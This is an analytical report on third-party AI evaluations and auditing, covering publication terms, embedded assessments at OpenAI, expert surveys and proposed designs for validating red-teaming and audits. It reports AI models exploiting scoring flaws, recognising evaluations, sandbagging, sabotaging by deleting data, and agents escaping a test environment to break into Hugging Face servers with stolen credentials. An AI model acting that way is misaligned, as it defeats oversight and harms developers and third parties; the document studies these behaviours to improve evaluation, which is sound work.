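OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives examples of results that depended on how the test was run. METR's first measurement suggested that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about six hours. In a simulated cyberattack, UK AISI improved a model's performance by up to 59% by raising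 the amount of text it could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Performance was still rising at the higher limit, so a tester with a small budget would have underestimated the danger.

Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for covert misbehaviour, tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead the developer to block its release. The model answered correctly. But in 52% of those samples, its recorded reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment evaluation, compared with none in a comparison set, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have been more reassured. OpenAI says it has given METR and Apollo access to such reasoning for its evaluations since GPT-5.

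Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even the best outside assessments lack features standard in established industries, such as auditors' extensive use of non-public information. Most assessments use public products and documents. When companies grant more access, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence what the evaluator examines, when, and how much it publishes.

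The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the first level, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company. At the second, they examine the company more broadly and rely less on what it tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any material deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible. The paper also warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Several of the 48 authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies or models, so they have an interest in more auditing, although the limits on auditors' access are documented.

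### Who can block a finding

If a company can block publication, the published reports are a biased sample. Suppose evaluators carry out ten assessments, five of which find serious problems, and companies block four of those five. The public then sees six reports, only one of which describes serious problems, and concludes that the rate is about 17% when it is actually 50%.

Publication terms vary even between METR's projects with OpenAI. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and its report states that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. METR had considerable access, including to the model's raw reasoning and to a "railfree" version. For METR's broader *Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information and let METR publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments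 for Frontier AI* (2026). METR still removed some supporting context from that report and did not mark each omission.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends detailed public reports at least once a quarter, with guarantees that developers can't block them. It also considers an exit clause that would let a developer withdraw. Such a clause might persuade more companies to take part, but it would also let them suppress the worst findings. Evaluators face this trade-off because they have little leverage over a company that can refuse to let them in.

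OpenAI began the most ambitious recent experiment in outside access on 16 November 2026. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would examine OpenAI's work from inside the company.

| Organisation | Subject of its assessment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity, to monitor and debug training |
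| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own evaluations capture behaviour such as deception |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, so readers can at least learn where evidence is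 missing.

Critics compare these terms with Sam Altman's promise in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it doesn't meet the promise but praises the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do it. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. That is a fair concern about independence, but findings that go straight to the people training a model may be more likely to change it than a critical public report.

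Evaluators can depend on others besides the companies. In November 2026, *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI evaluation centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The request raised concerns about the centre's independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some private evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much research on AI risk. Such ties may influence which dangers an organisation looks for, though they don't make a measurement wrong.

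### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also rely on employees who can explain what the documents leave out. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. The background was an incident OpenAI disclosed in July, in which a large group of its AI agents got out of their test environment and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

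OpenAI says it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but has not described the violations in more detail.

The researchers dispute this. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that the company gave the way he did it as the reason for his dismissal, with no further details. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems and had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. In the letter, the researchers also say they fear that communications about the dismissals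 have discouraged open disagreement inside the company.

The two accounts are partly compatible. Someone can break a rule on sensitive information while trying to help an evaluator, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who embarrass it. To judge the case, outsiders would need to see the policy, the messages and how OpenAI treated similar breaches. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who have read Korbak's account may now be more cautious with METR. That could make embedded assessments less informative, especially when an evaluator doesn't yet know which documents to request.

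### What experts recommend

Surveys show strong expert support for the main practices. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts from leading AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 possible company practices, and 51 experts replied. Of those who replied, 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that companies should assess risks before deployment, run dangerous-capability evaluations, commission third-party audits, restrict unsafe uses and carry out red-teaming.

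On average, respondents agreed with each of the 50 statements, so the survey is good evidence of consensus but weak evidence about which practices matter most. The statements were about what companies should do, and an expert can reasonably endorse an easy precaution without believing it achieves much. Nearly half of the people contacted didn't reply, and they may have been less supportive.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues came closer to asking about effects in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They asked 76 experts in fields that included critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks about 27 measures. Three measures stood out: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before deployment, and risk assessments before deployment. More than 60%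 of experts agreed that each was effective in all four risk areas studied, and more than 40% included each in their preferred combination of measures.

Despite the title, these are experts' perceptions of effectiveness. They would deserve more weight if the experts had a record of correctly predicting how AI affects behaviour, but the evidence on this is discouraging. Forecasters greatly overestimated novices' success with AI in the Active Site trial. Those forecasters learned the size of their error, but the respondents to these two surveys have had no such feedback, because nobody yet knows whether red-teaming or audits reduced harm.

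The 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues is a newer endorsement, though not a survey. Its authors come from more than 20 organisations, but most contributed to particular sections and don't necessarily endorse every claim.

### Why companies keep doing it

If there is so little evidence that these practices work, something else must explain why they are so widespread. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) propose that the explanation is reassurance. Their argument starts with the limits of the tools. Human raters give incomplete and inconsistent feedback, so training based on it can't remove every unsafe ability, and testing can't find all the ones that remain. Even a simple program with 30 yes-or-no branches can have 2^30, or about a billion, paths through it, and a language model accepts far more varied inputs than that. Repeating the cycle of training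 and red-teaming removes more of the unsafe abilities, but not all of them.

Governments and the public still want assurances. Spelda and Stritecky argue that companies meet this demand with visible risk-management routines, such as red-teaming, and with announcements that admit the tools' limits and promise research to overcome them. They credit these practices, rather than the tools' actual capabilities, with making claims about AI safety acceptable.

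The first half of this argument is convincing, since no company can guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe. The second half is an interpretation of companies' behaviour, and the paper doesn't measure whether anyone felt reassured. A safety measure can also be useful without guaranteeing safety. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, stopped most test attacks but not all.

Imitation probably plays a part too. The twelve companies with safety frameworks might have copied the idea because it was sensible or because they didn't want to look careless. A company that mainly wanted to look responsible would be tempted to copy the document but leave out anything that could force it to delay a product. The Future of Life Institute says that recent frameworks are fuller but have "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over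 decisions. Those omissions are consistent with imitation, but also with honest uncertainty about where to set a threshold.

Law better explains the recent timing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated frameworks as deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. A legal duty can preserve a useless practice for decades. If it requires companies to act on results as well as produce them, it can also make it harder for them to drop a useful practice, as Anthropic dropped its pause commitments.

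Evaluators' incentives may influence which tests stay in use. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that evidence of a frightening new ability attracts attention from journalists, company founders and social media, so evaluation organisations feel pressure to look for such abilities. Leicht would separate the people who carry out evaluations from those who campaign to make them compulsory. Leicht's account of these incentives is plausible but rests on argument. It would help explain why there are many tests of what models can do and few studies of whether testing helps.

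A practice can work even if companies adopted it for one of these reasons. Handwashing prevents infections whether nurses do it because a rule requires it, because colleagues do it or because patients like to see it. The reasons companies red-team their models mostly affect how much weight to give the fact that they all do it. Adoption by twelve companies would be evidence that red-teaming works if they had each started independently after seeing it work, but it is little more evidence than adoption by one company if they copied one another.

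Some details of these practices look more like convention than the practices themselves do. For example, FAR.AI and Anthropic use different cutoffs for how many harmful requests a jailbreak must work on, and neither cutoff appears to come from a study of how many answers an attacker needs. UK AISI's guidance describes three tiers of testing: automated tests that take a few days, partly manual tests that take one to two weeks, and intensive work that can take several weeks.

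UK AISI's tiers are sensible because worrying results in one tier lead to closer scrutiny in the next, so the testing should count as more than ritual. But the later tiers examine only the models that the first tier flags. If the first tier's automated tests miss 30% of dangerous models, the whole process can catch at most 70%. UK AISI lists as an open question how far results from one tier can substitute for those from a higher tier.

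### Precaution before proof

Supporters of these practices can reply that waiting for proof is itself risky. Casper, who led the Belfer study, made this case with Krueger and Hadfield-Menell in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They accept that evidence is essential but argue that demanding too much of it before regulating leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to study. They point to the debates over tobacco in about 1965 and fossil fuels in about 1985, when calls for more evidence helped industries delay regulation. They propose that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, and they set out 15 goals for such rules.

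The two historical cases are persuasive but selective, because the early warnings were right in both. The heartbeat drugs are a counterexample, since they turned out to increase deaths. Red-teaming is unlikely to do comparable direct harm. Its main dangers are that it takes up skilled people's time and that a clean result makes a company or regulator overconfident.

The argument from precaution is strongest for measures that take little effort and also generate information, such as reporting incidents or recording how many attempts an attack took. Long delays and broad refusals can greatly hinder legitimate users, including defenders and medical researchers, so they need either better evidence or a more severe danger to justify them.

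Precaution can also count against relying on evaluations. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that these regimes put the burden of proof on the public, because companies can proceed until somebody shows that a particular model is dangerous. It would put that burden on the companies, and it cites UK AISI's statement that its tests are not comprehensive safety assessments. UK AISI agrees that the science is too immature for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe. Because current tests couldn't prove a model safe before it is built, requiring developers to provide that proof might stop development in practice, whereas requiring critics to prove danger allows it to continue. Better tests would help under either rule, but the choice of rule matters more while tests are this weak.

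## How the missing validation studies could be run

Most of the missing studies would use ordinary methods, such as planted errors, random assignment and forecasts written down in advance. Developers already have the models, testers and users needed for these studies. Each practice needs its own study design because each is supposed to do something different.

### Planting flaws for red teams to find

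A red team's report doesn't show how many flaws the team missed. To measure that, researchers can train a model to misbehave in known ways and count how many of these planted flaws a team finds.

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers during training, and to hide this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without that access failed. With only four teams, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. Because only one team lacked the data, it may have failed for some other reason.

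People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* used AI agents instead. A single agent found the same objective in 13% of runs, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Agents can make as many attempts as a statistical analysis needs, but they sometimes fail in ways that people wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation.

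Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before a release. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign models. A researcher working with an automated agent classified all five correctly within two hours, which random guessing would do about 3% of the time. The agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one saboteur. The researcher found the evidence against the other two by reading the most suspicious of thousands of transcripts. This is good evidence that the audit catches sabotage, but only for models that make no effort to hide it.

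Concealment makes auditing much harder. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team tried to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. It classified only one correctly after 160 person-hours, and two after another 80.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent with ten guesses per run identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the models, and in 58.0% with the best extra tool. Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. A company could therefore make its red team look twice as good by planting flaws that are easier to find.

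A team could also find every planted flaw by reporting everything that looks odd. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, guarded against this by checking every report. They planted one flaw in each of 24 medical prediction models, added eight clean models, and fixed the answer key and judging rules in advance. GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs, but 60% of its 1,089 checkable reports failed the check. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, while 15% of all checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model.

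A similar study of red-teaming could use 30 copies of a language model, 20 with one planted flaw each and 10 clean. Two teams would examine each copy, one for 20 person-hours and the other for 80, with assignments made at random. Researchers would compare the share of planted flaws found and the number of false alarms. This would take 3,000 person-hours, or about $450,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. With 20 flaws, the study could detect only a large difference, such as 16 found in the long exercises and 8 in the short ones.

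The main source of bias is that planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The organisers could reduce this bias by including retired models whose flaws were discovered only after release, and disguising the models' names.

Finding a flaw in a model reduces harm only if the flaw is then fixed and the fix works. To test whether its fixes work, a company could fix minor flaws in random order and count how often each one appears in real conversations. If they do, the fixed flaws should become rarer than those not yet fixed.

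### Estimating what two teams missed

Planted flaws show how good a team is at finding known problems. To estimate how many unknown problems remain, two teams can search the same model independently and compare their lists. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They tag some, release them and see how many of the next catch have tags.

As an illustration, suppose one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all flaws, its own 30 imply a total of

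N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100.

The teams found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different flaws, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain unseen. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses a standard correction for small samples to estimate unrecorded infections. Here, the same correction gives a total of about 97 flaws, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65 to 129, so the number of unseen flaws could be as low as 7 or as high as 71.

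The method assumes that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold for red teams. If both teams start from the same public collection of attacks, they will find many of the same flaws, and the larger overlap will make the estimate too low. With 20 flaws in common instead of 12, the estimated total falls to 60. The teams would have found 50 different flaws between them, so only 10 would seem to remain, even though the model is no safer. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither team's methods could reveal.

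If the teams divide the work between them, the estimate will be too high, because they will overlap less than independent teams would. The estimate also depends on the rule for deciding whether two flaws are the same. If a strict judge accepts only six of the 12 shared flaws as matches, the estimate doubles to 200.

More teams help because researchers can then estimate some of the dependence between them. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for counting cases of disease. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. The estimate is still approximate. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) simulated 5,000 cases of disease and three overlapping reporting systems,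 and no method was unbiased in every scenario. In the most complex scenario, methods that allowed for earlier detections came within 20–30% of the true total. A company that gets an estimate of 42 unseen flaws should probably treat it as a minimum.

For ordinary users, the number of remaining flaws matters less than the chance of running into one. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. Its baseline is the older Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 12 types have each appeared once in 10,000 sessions, the estimated chance that the next session reveals a new type is 0.12%.

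A developer who keeps checking that estimate and stops testing when it looks good will tend to stop on a lucky result. Li and colleagues use a method whose limit stays valid however often it is checked, so developers could use it to decide when to stop testing. The method assumes that the test sessions resemble real use or differ from it in a known way, so it provides little information about an attacker who invents a new approach after release.

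### How large an uplift trial must be

The natural way to check dangerous-capability evaluations is to run an uplift trial with the same main outcome and internet-only comparison group as Active Site's. Researchers can use that trial's baseline of 6.6% to calculate how many participants a new trial needs.

If p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ the rate with it, the number of people in each group is approximately

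n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, n is 7.85 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 317 people per group. The table applies the formula to other effects.

| Success without AI and with it | Ratio | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% and 9.9% | 1.5 | 1,087 |
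| 6.6% and 13.2% | 2 | 317 |
| 6.6% and 19.8% | 3 | 99 |
| 6.6% and 33.0% | 5 | 32 |
| 55.3% and 68.8% (cell culture) | 1.25 | 199 |

Stricter standards require more people. A study needs about 526 people per group to have a 95% chance of detecting a doubling. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005, which requires about 539 per group for the usual 80% chance.

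At the Active Site trial's average cost per participant, a trial with 317 people in each group would cost about $7.9 million. Some costs wouldn't grow with the number of participants, but the organisers would need more laboratory space or have to run the trial in several rounds. Recruitment is also hard. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people to their planning trial, which didn't require eight weeks in a laboratory. Over 2,000 registered, and the trial eventually produced 527 usable red teams.

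Small trials are cheaper but can encourage false confidence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* concluded from its trial of 20 novices that neither Beam nor its rival gives novices material help. Even if all 20 had failed, the true success rate could have been as high as 14%. The report says Reflection, which developed Beam, has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Studies can get more information from the same number of people by measuring intermediate outcomes. Hong and colleagues registered a milestone for each task in advance. In cell culture, for example, the milestone was one generation of cells with over 70% alive, while full success was three generations in a row with over 85% alive. Most milestones came late in the work, so they didn't distinguish people who had made good early progress from those who had made almost none.

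Romero-Severson and colleagues propose splitting the work into segments that everyone can attempt, even after failing the previous one. In their pilot, participants had to pass each day to reach the next. On the first attempt, nearly everyone passed the first day, but on the second day only one of four people without AI passed, compared with three of five with it. These numbers are tiny, and the groups are no longer random once people drop out. If the organisers gave everyone fresh materials for each segment, every comparison would still be between randomly assigned groups.

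An intermediate outcome is still a surrogate for the final one. In the Active Site trial, the AI group did better on nearly every step but not on completing all the core tasks. Researchers should choose one main outcome in advance and use the results on individual steps to help explain it.

To test whether benchmark scores predict uplift, the organisers would also have to assign each participant to a single model. With 317 people per group, a trial of four models with a wide range of scores, plus one internet-only group, would need about 1,585 people. Even a trial of that size would give only four points on a graph of uplift against benchmark score.

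A standing trial could spread this work over several years. It would add new models as they came out, and each intake would include its own internet group, because websites and people's skills change too. Four intakes the size of the Active Site trial would total 612 people, nearly as many as the 634 needed to detect a doubling. If newer models helped more, analysts couldn't just pool the results, but they could estimate the trend. The main bias would remain, because volunteers in a well-stocked laboratory differ from people who want to cause harm.

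### Scoring the readers of model cards

A model card works if it helps readers make better choices, so an experiment should measure those choices. Researchers could recruit engineers and managers who choose AI models at work and give each ten possible uses, such as tutoring children or summarising medical records. For each use, participants would decide whether to deploy a given model and which safeguards to add.

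The researchers would randomly assign participants to receive the developer's full card, a two-page version or only a basic product description. They would disguise the models' names so that participants couldn't rely on a company's reputation. Before the experiment, independent testers would establish which models fail in which uses, and a panel would use the results to write an answer key. The main outcome would be the share of unsuitable models that participants approved. The researchers should also count the suitable models that participants rejected, because an alarming card could lead participants to approve fewer unsuitable models while also making them reject more suitable ones.

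Suppose participants without a card approve 40% of the unsuitable models, and a good card would lower this to 30%. If each participant made only one such decision, the formula used for uplift trials would require about 353 people per group, or 1,059 across the three groups. If each made several decisions, the study would need somewhat fewer people. Paying 1,059 professionals $200 each would cost about $212,000, not counting the tests needed to produce the answer key.

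The main source of bias is that participants who are given a card and paid to take part will probably read it more carefully than a busy engineer who has already chosen a model. The experiment would therefore show what a card can do under good conditions. If the full card made no difference even then, developers would have little reason to expect it to help in practice.

A website that hosts models could follow up with a field test. It could show the limitations section at the top of the model's page to a random half of visitors and leave it further down for the rest. It could then ask people who downloaded the model how they used it, although those who answered might be unusually careful. Liang and colleagues, who added model cards to 42 Hugging Face models, could compare only downloads.

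### Releasing a model in random order

Companies already release models to some users before others. If they chose the early users at random, they could compare them with similar users still on the old model during the same week, so that news and holidays would affect both groups.

OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update made this kind of comparison but measured whether users liked the model. In a safety rollout, the company would measure harmful replies and decide in advance on the definitions, the grader and the threshold for stopping. Many changes would be easy to detect. For example, encouragement of emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. By the same formula, a company would need about 92,000 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that large, and more if the harmful replies came from a few heavy users. For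 a popular chatbot, most of the extra cost would be grading.

This design tests whether the new model behaves worse than the old one and how early the company could detect that in a small first stage. To learn whether staging itself prevents harm, the company would also have to record which problems it found at each stage and whether it fixed them before the next. It could then estimate how many more people would have encountered each problem in an immediate full release.

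When a company has a model that finds software flaws but can't help every project at once, it could test whether a head start helps defenders by choosing at random which projects get access first. Researchers would compare how many serious flaws each group had fixed after 90 days, and how many of them had been exploited by attackers after six months. The main bias is spillover. Projects share code, so a fix in one may protect another that is still waiting, and attackers may switch to projects without early access. Putting projects that share code in the same group would reduce the first problem but not the second.

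Under a stepwise rollout, every group eventually gets access, but in random order. A useful precedent from surgery is the World Health Organization's checklist, which has staff confirm details such as the patient's identity and the planned operation. A 2009 study of eight hospitals around the world found that deaths fell from 1.5% before the checklist to 0.8% after it, and complications fell from 11% to 7%. But when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted checklists, deaths within 30 days fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could easily be chance.

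Neither study compared these hospitals with others that weren't using the checklist during the same period. Researchers in Norway ran a stronger test by introducing the checklist to surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths across both hospitals was not statistically significant.

The results may differ partly because staff used the checklist differently. A surgical team can tick every box without paying attention, much as a company can complete a red-team exercise and ignore the findings. Trials of AI safety practices should therefore record how thoroughly people carried out the practice and what happened afterwards. The checklist also shows why one impressive before-and-after result is weak support for requiring a practice everywhere.

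### Registering forecasts before release

Every pre-release test implies a forecast of what will happen after release, but companies rarely state that forecast precisely enough to check. They could deposit numerical forecasts with an outside organisation before each release and later publish how accurate they were. For example, a company could forecast how often a model will give unsafe medical advice, or the chance that someone will find a universal jailbreak within 90 days.

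For yes-or-no events, a common measure is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A company that forecasts a 10% chance that someone will find a jailbreak scores 0.81 if someone does and 0.01 if nobody does. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their real belief. One score means little, so the company needs to score many forecasts and compare them with a simple baseline, such as assuming that the new model will do as well as the last.

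Liu and Yang's study shows why it helps to write down expectations. They expected at most 10% of the AI auditor's reports to fail the check, but 60% did. The auditor also found nearly every planted flaw, and without the written expectation, readers might have noticed only that result.

Registering forecasts takes a few days of staff time per release, the least of any of these designs. The main source of bias is that the company can influence the outcome by tightening a filter after release or looking less hard for the events it predicted wouldn't happen. The forecast should therefore specify how the company will search for incidents, and a dated log should record every later change to the model and its safeguards.

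These records would also help validate surrogates. Before accepting a surrogate, medical researchers want several trials in which treatments that improved it more also improved patients' health more. It isn't enough that patients with better readings live longer. The heartbeat drugs improved the readings but not patients' health. For AI, researchers would compare changes across many releases and safeguards. If larger falls in attack success rate consistently preceded larger falls in confirmed misuse, the rate would be a more trustworthy surrogate.

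A surrogate validated for existing safeguards may not be valid for a new kind. For example, if a developer trains a filter on the test's own prompts, the attack success rate may fall without any change in what real attackers can do. Researchers would therefore have to revalidate the surrogate whenever companies started using a new method to lower it.

### Rare harms, secrecy and short-lived models

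No trial of a feasible size can measure a safety practice's effect on the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each model has a 1% chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe, and a practice halves that chance. Detecting the difference would take about 4,700 model-years in each group, and many catastrophes would have to occur during the trial. Instead, researchers have to test the separate steps of the practice, such as whether red teams find planted flaws and whether fixes survive new attacks, and then infer the practice's effect on the risk from the results.

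Ethics also limits what researchers can randomise. A company shouldn't remove its protections against biological weapons for a random half of users. But it can randomise the number of red-team hours above its usual minimum, or the order in which people get something that can't be given to everyone at once. It can also compare two safeguards when nobody knows which is better. Each trial needs a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly doing worse.

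Secrecy is easier to handle, because an outside organisation can hold the answer key to a planted-flaw study and publish how many flaws each team found without describing any attack. A company that does badly will have a reason to keep the result private, so companies should announce each study before it starts, as medical researchers do with trials, so that outsiders will know if the results never appear.

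*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) interviewed experts about research with human participants. One noted that developers update models too often for people to evaluate every version. Another called existing trials of how people interact with AI "really methodologically poorly designed". Running trials faster to keep up with new models could easily make their design worse.

A better response is to study the practices more than the models. If 80 hours of red-teaming finds twice as many planted flaws as 20 hours in three successive models, that is a reason to expect a similar gain in the fourth. Sheshadri and colleagues released their 56 models so that others can keep testing auditing tools on them. But they trained all the models in their main results from Llama 3.3 70B, which is much less capable than current frontier models. Published answers can also end up in the training data of the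 AI agents later tested. A lasting programme would need to plant new flaws in newer models each year and keep some of the flaws secret.
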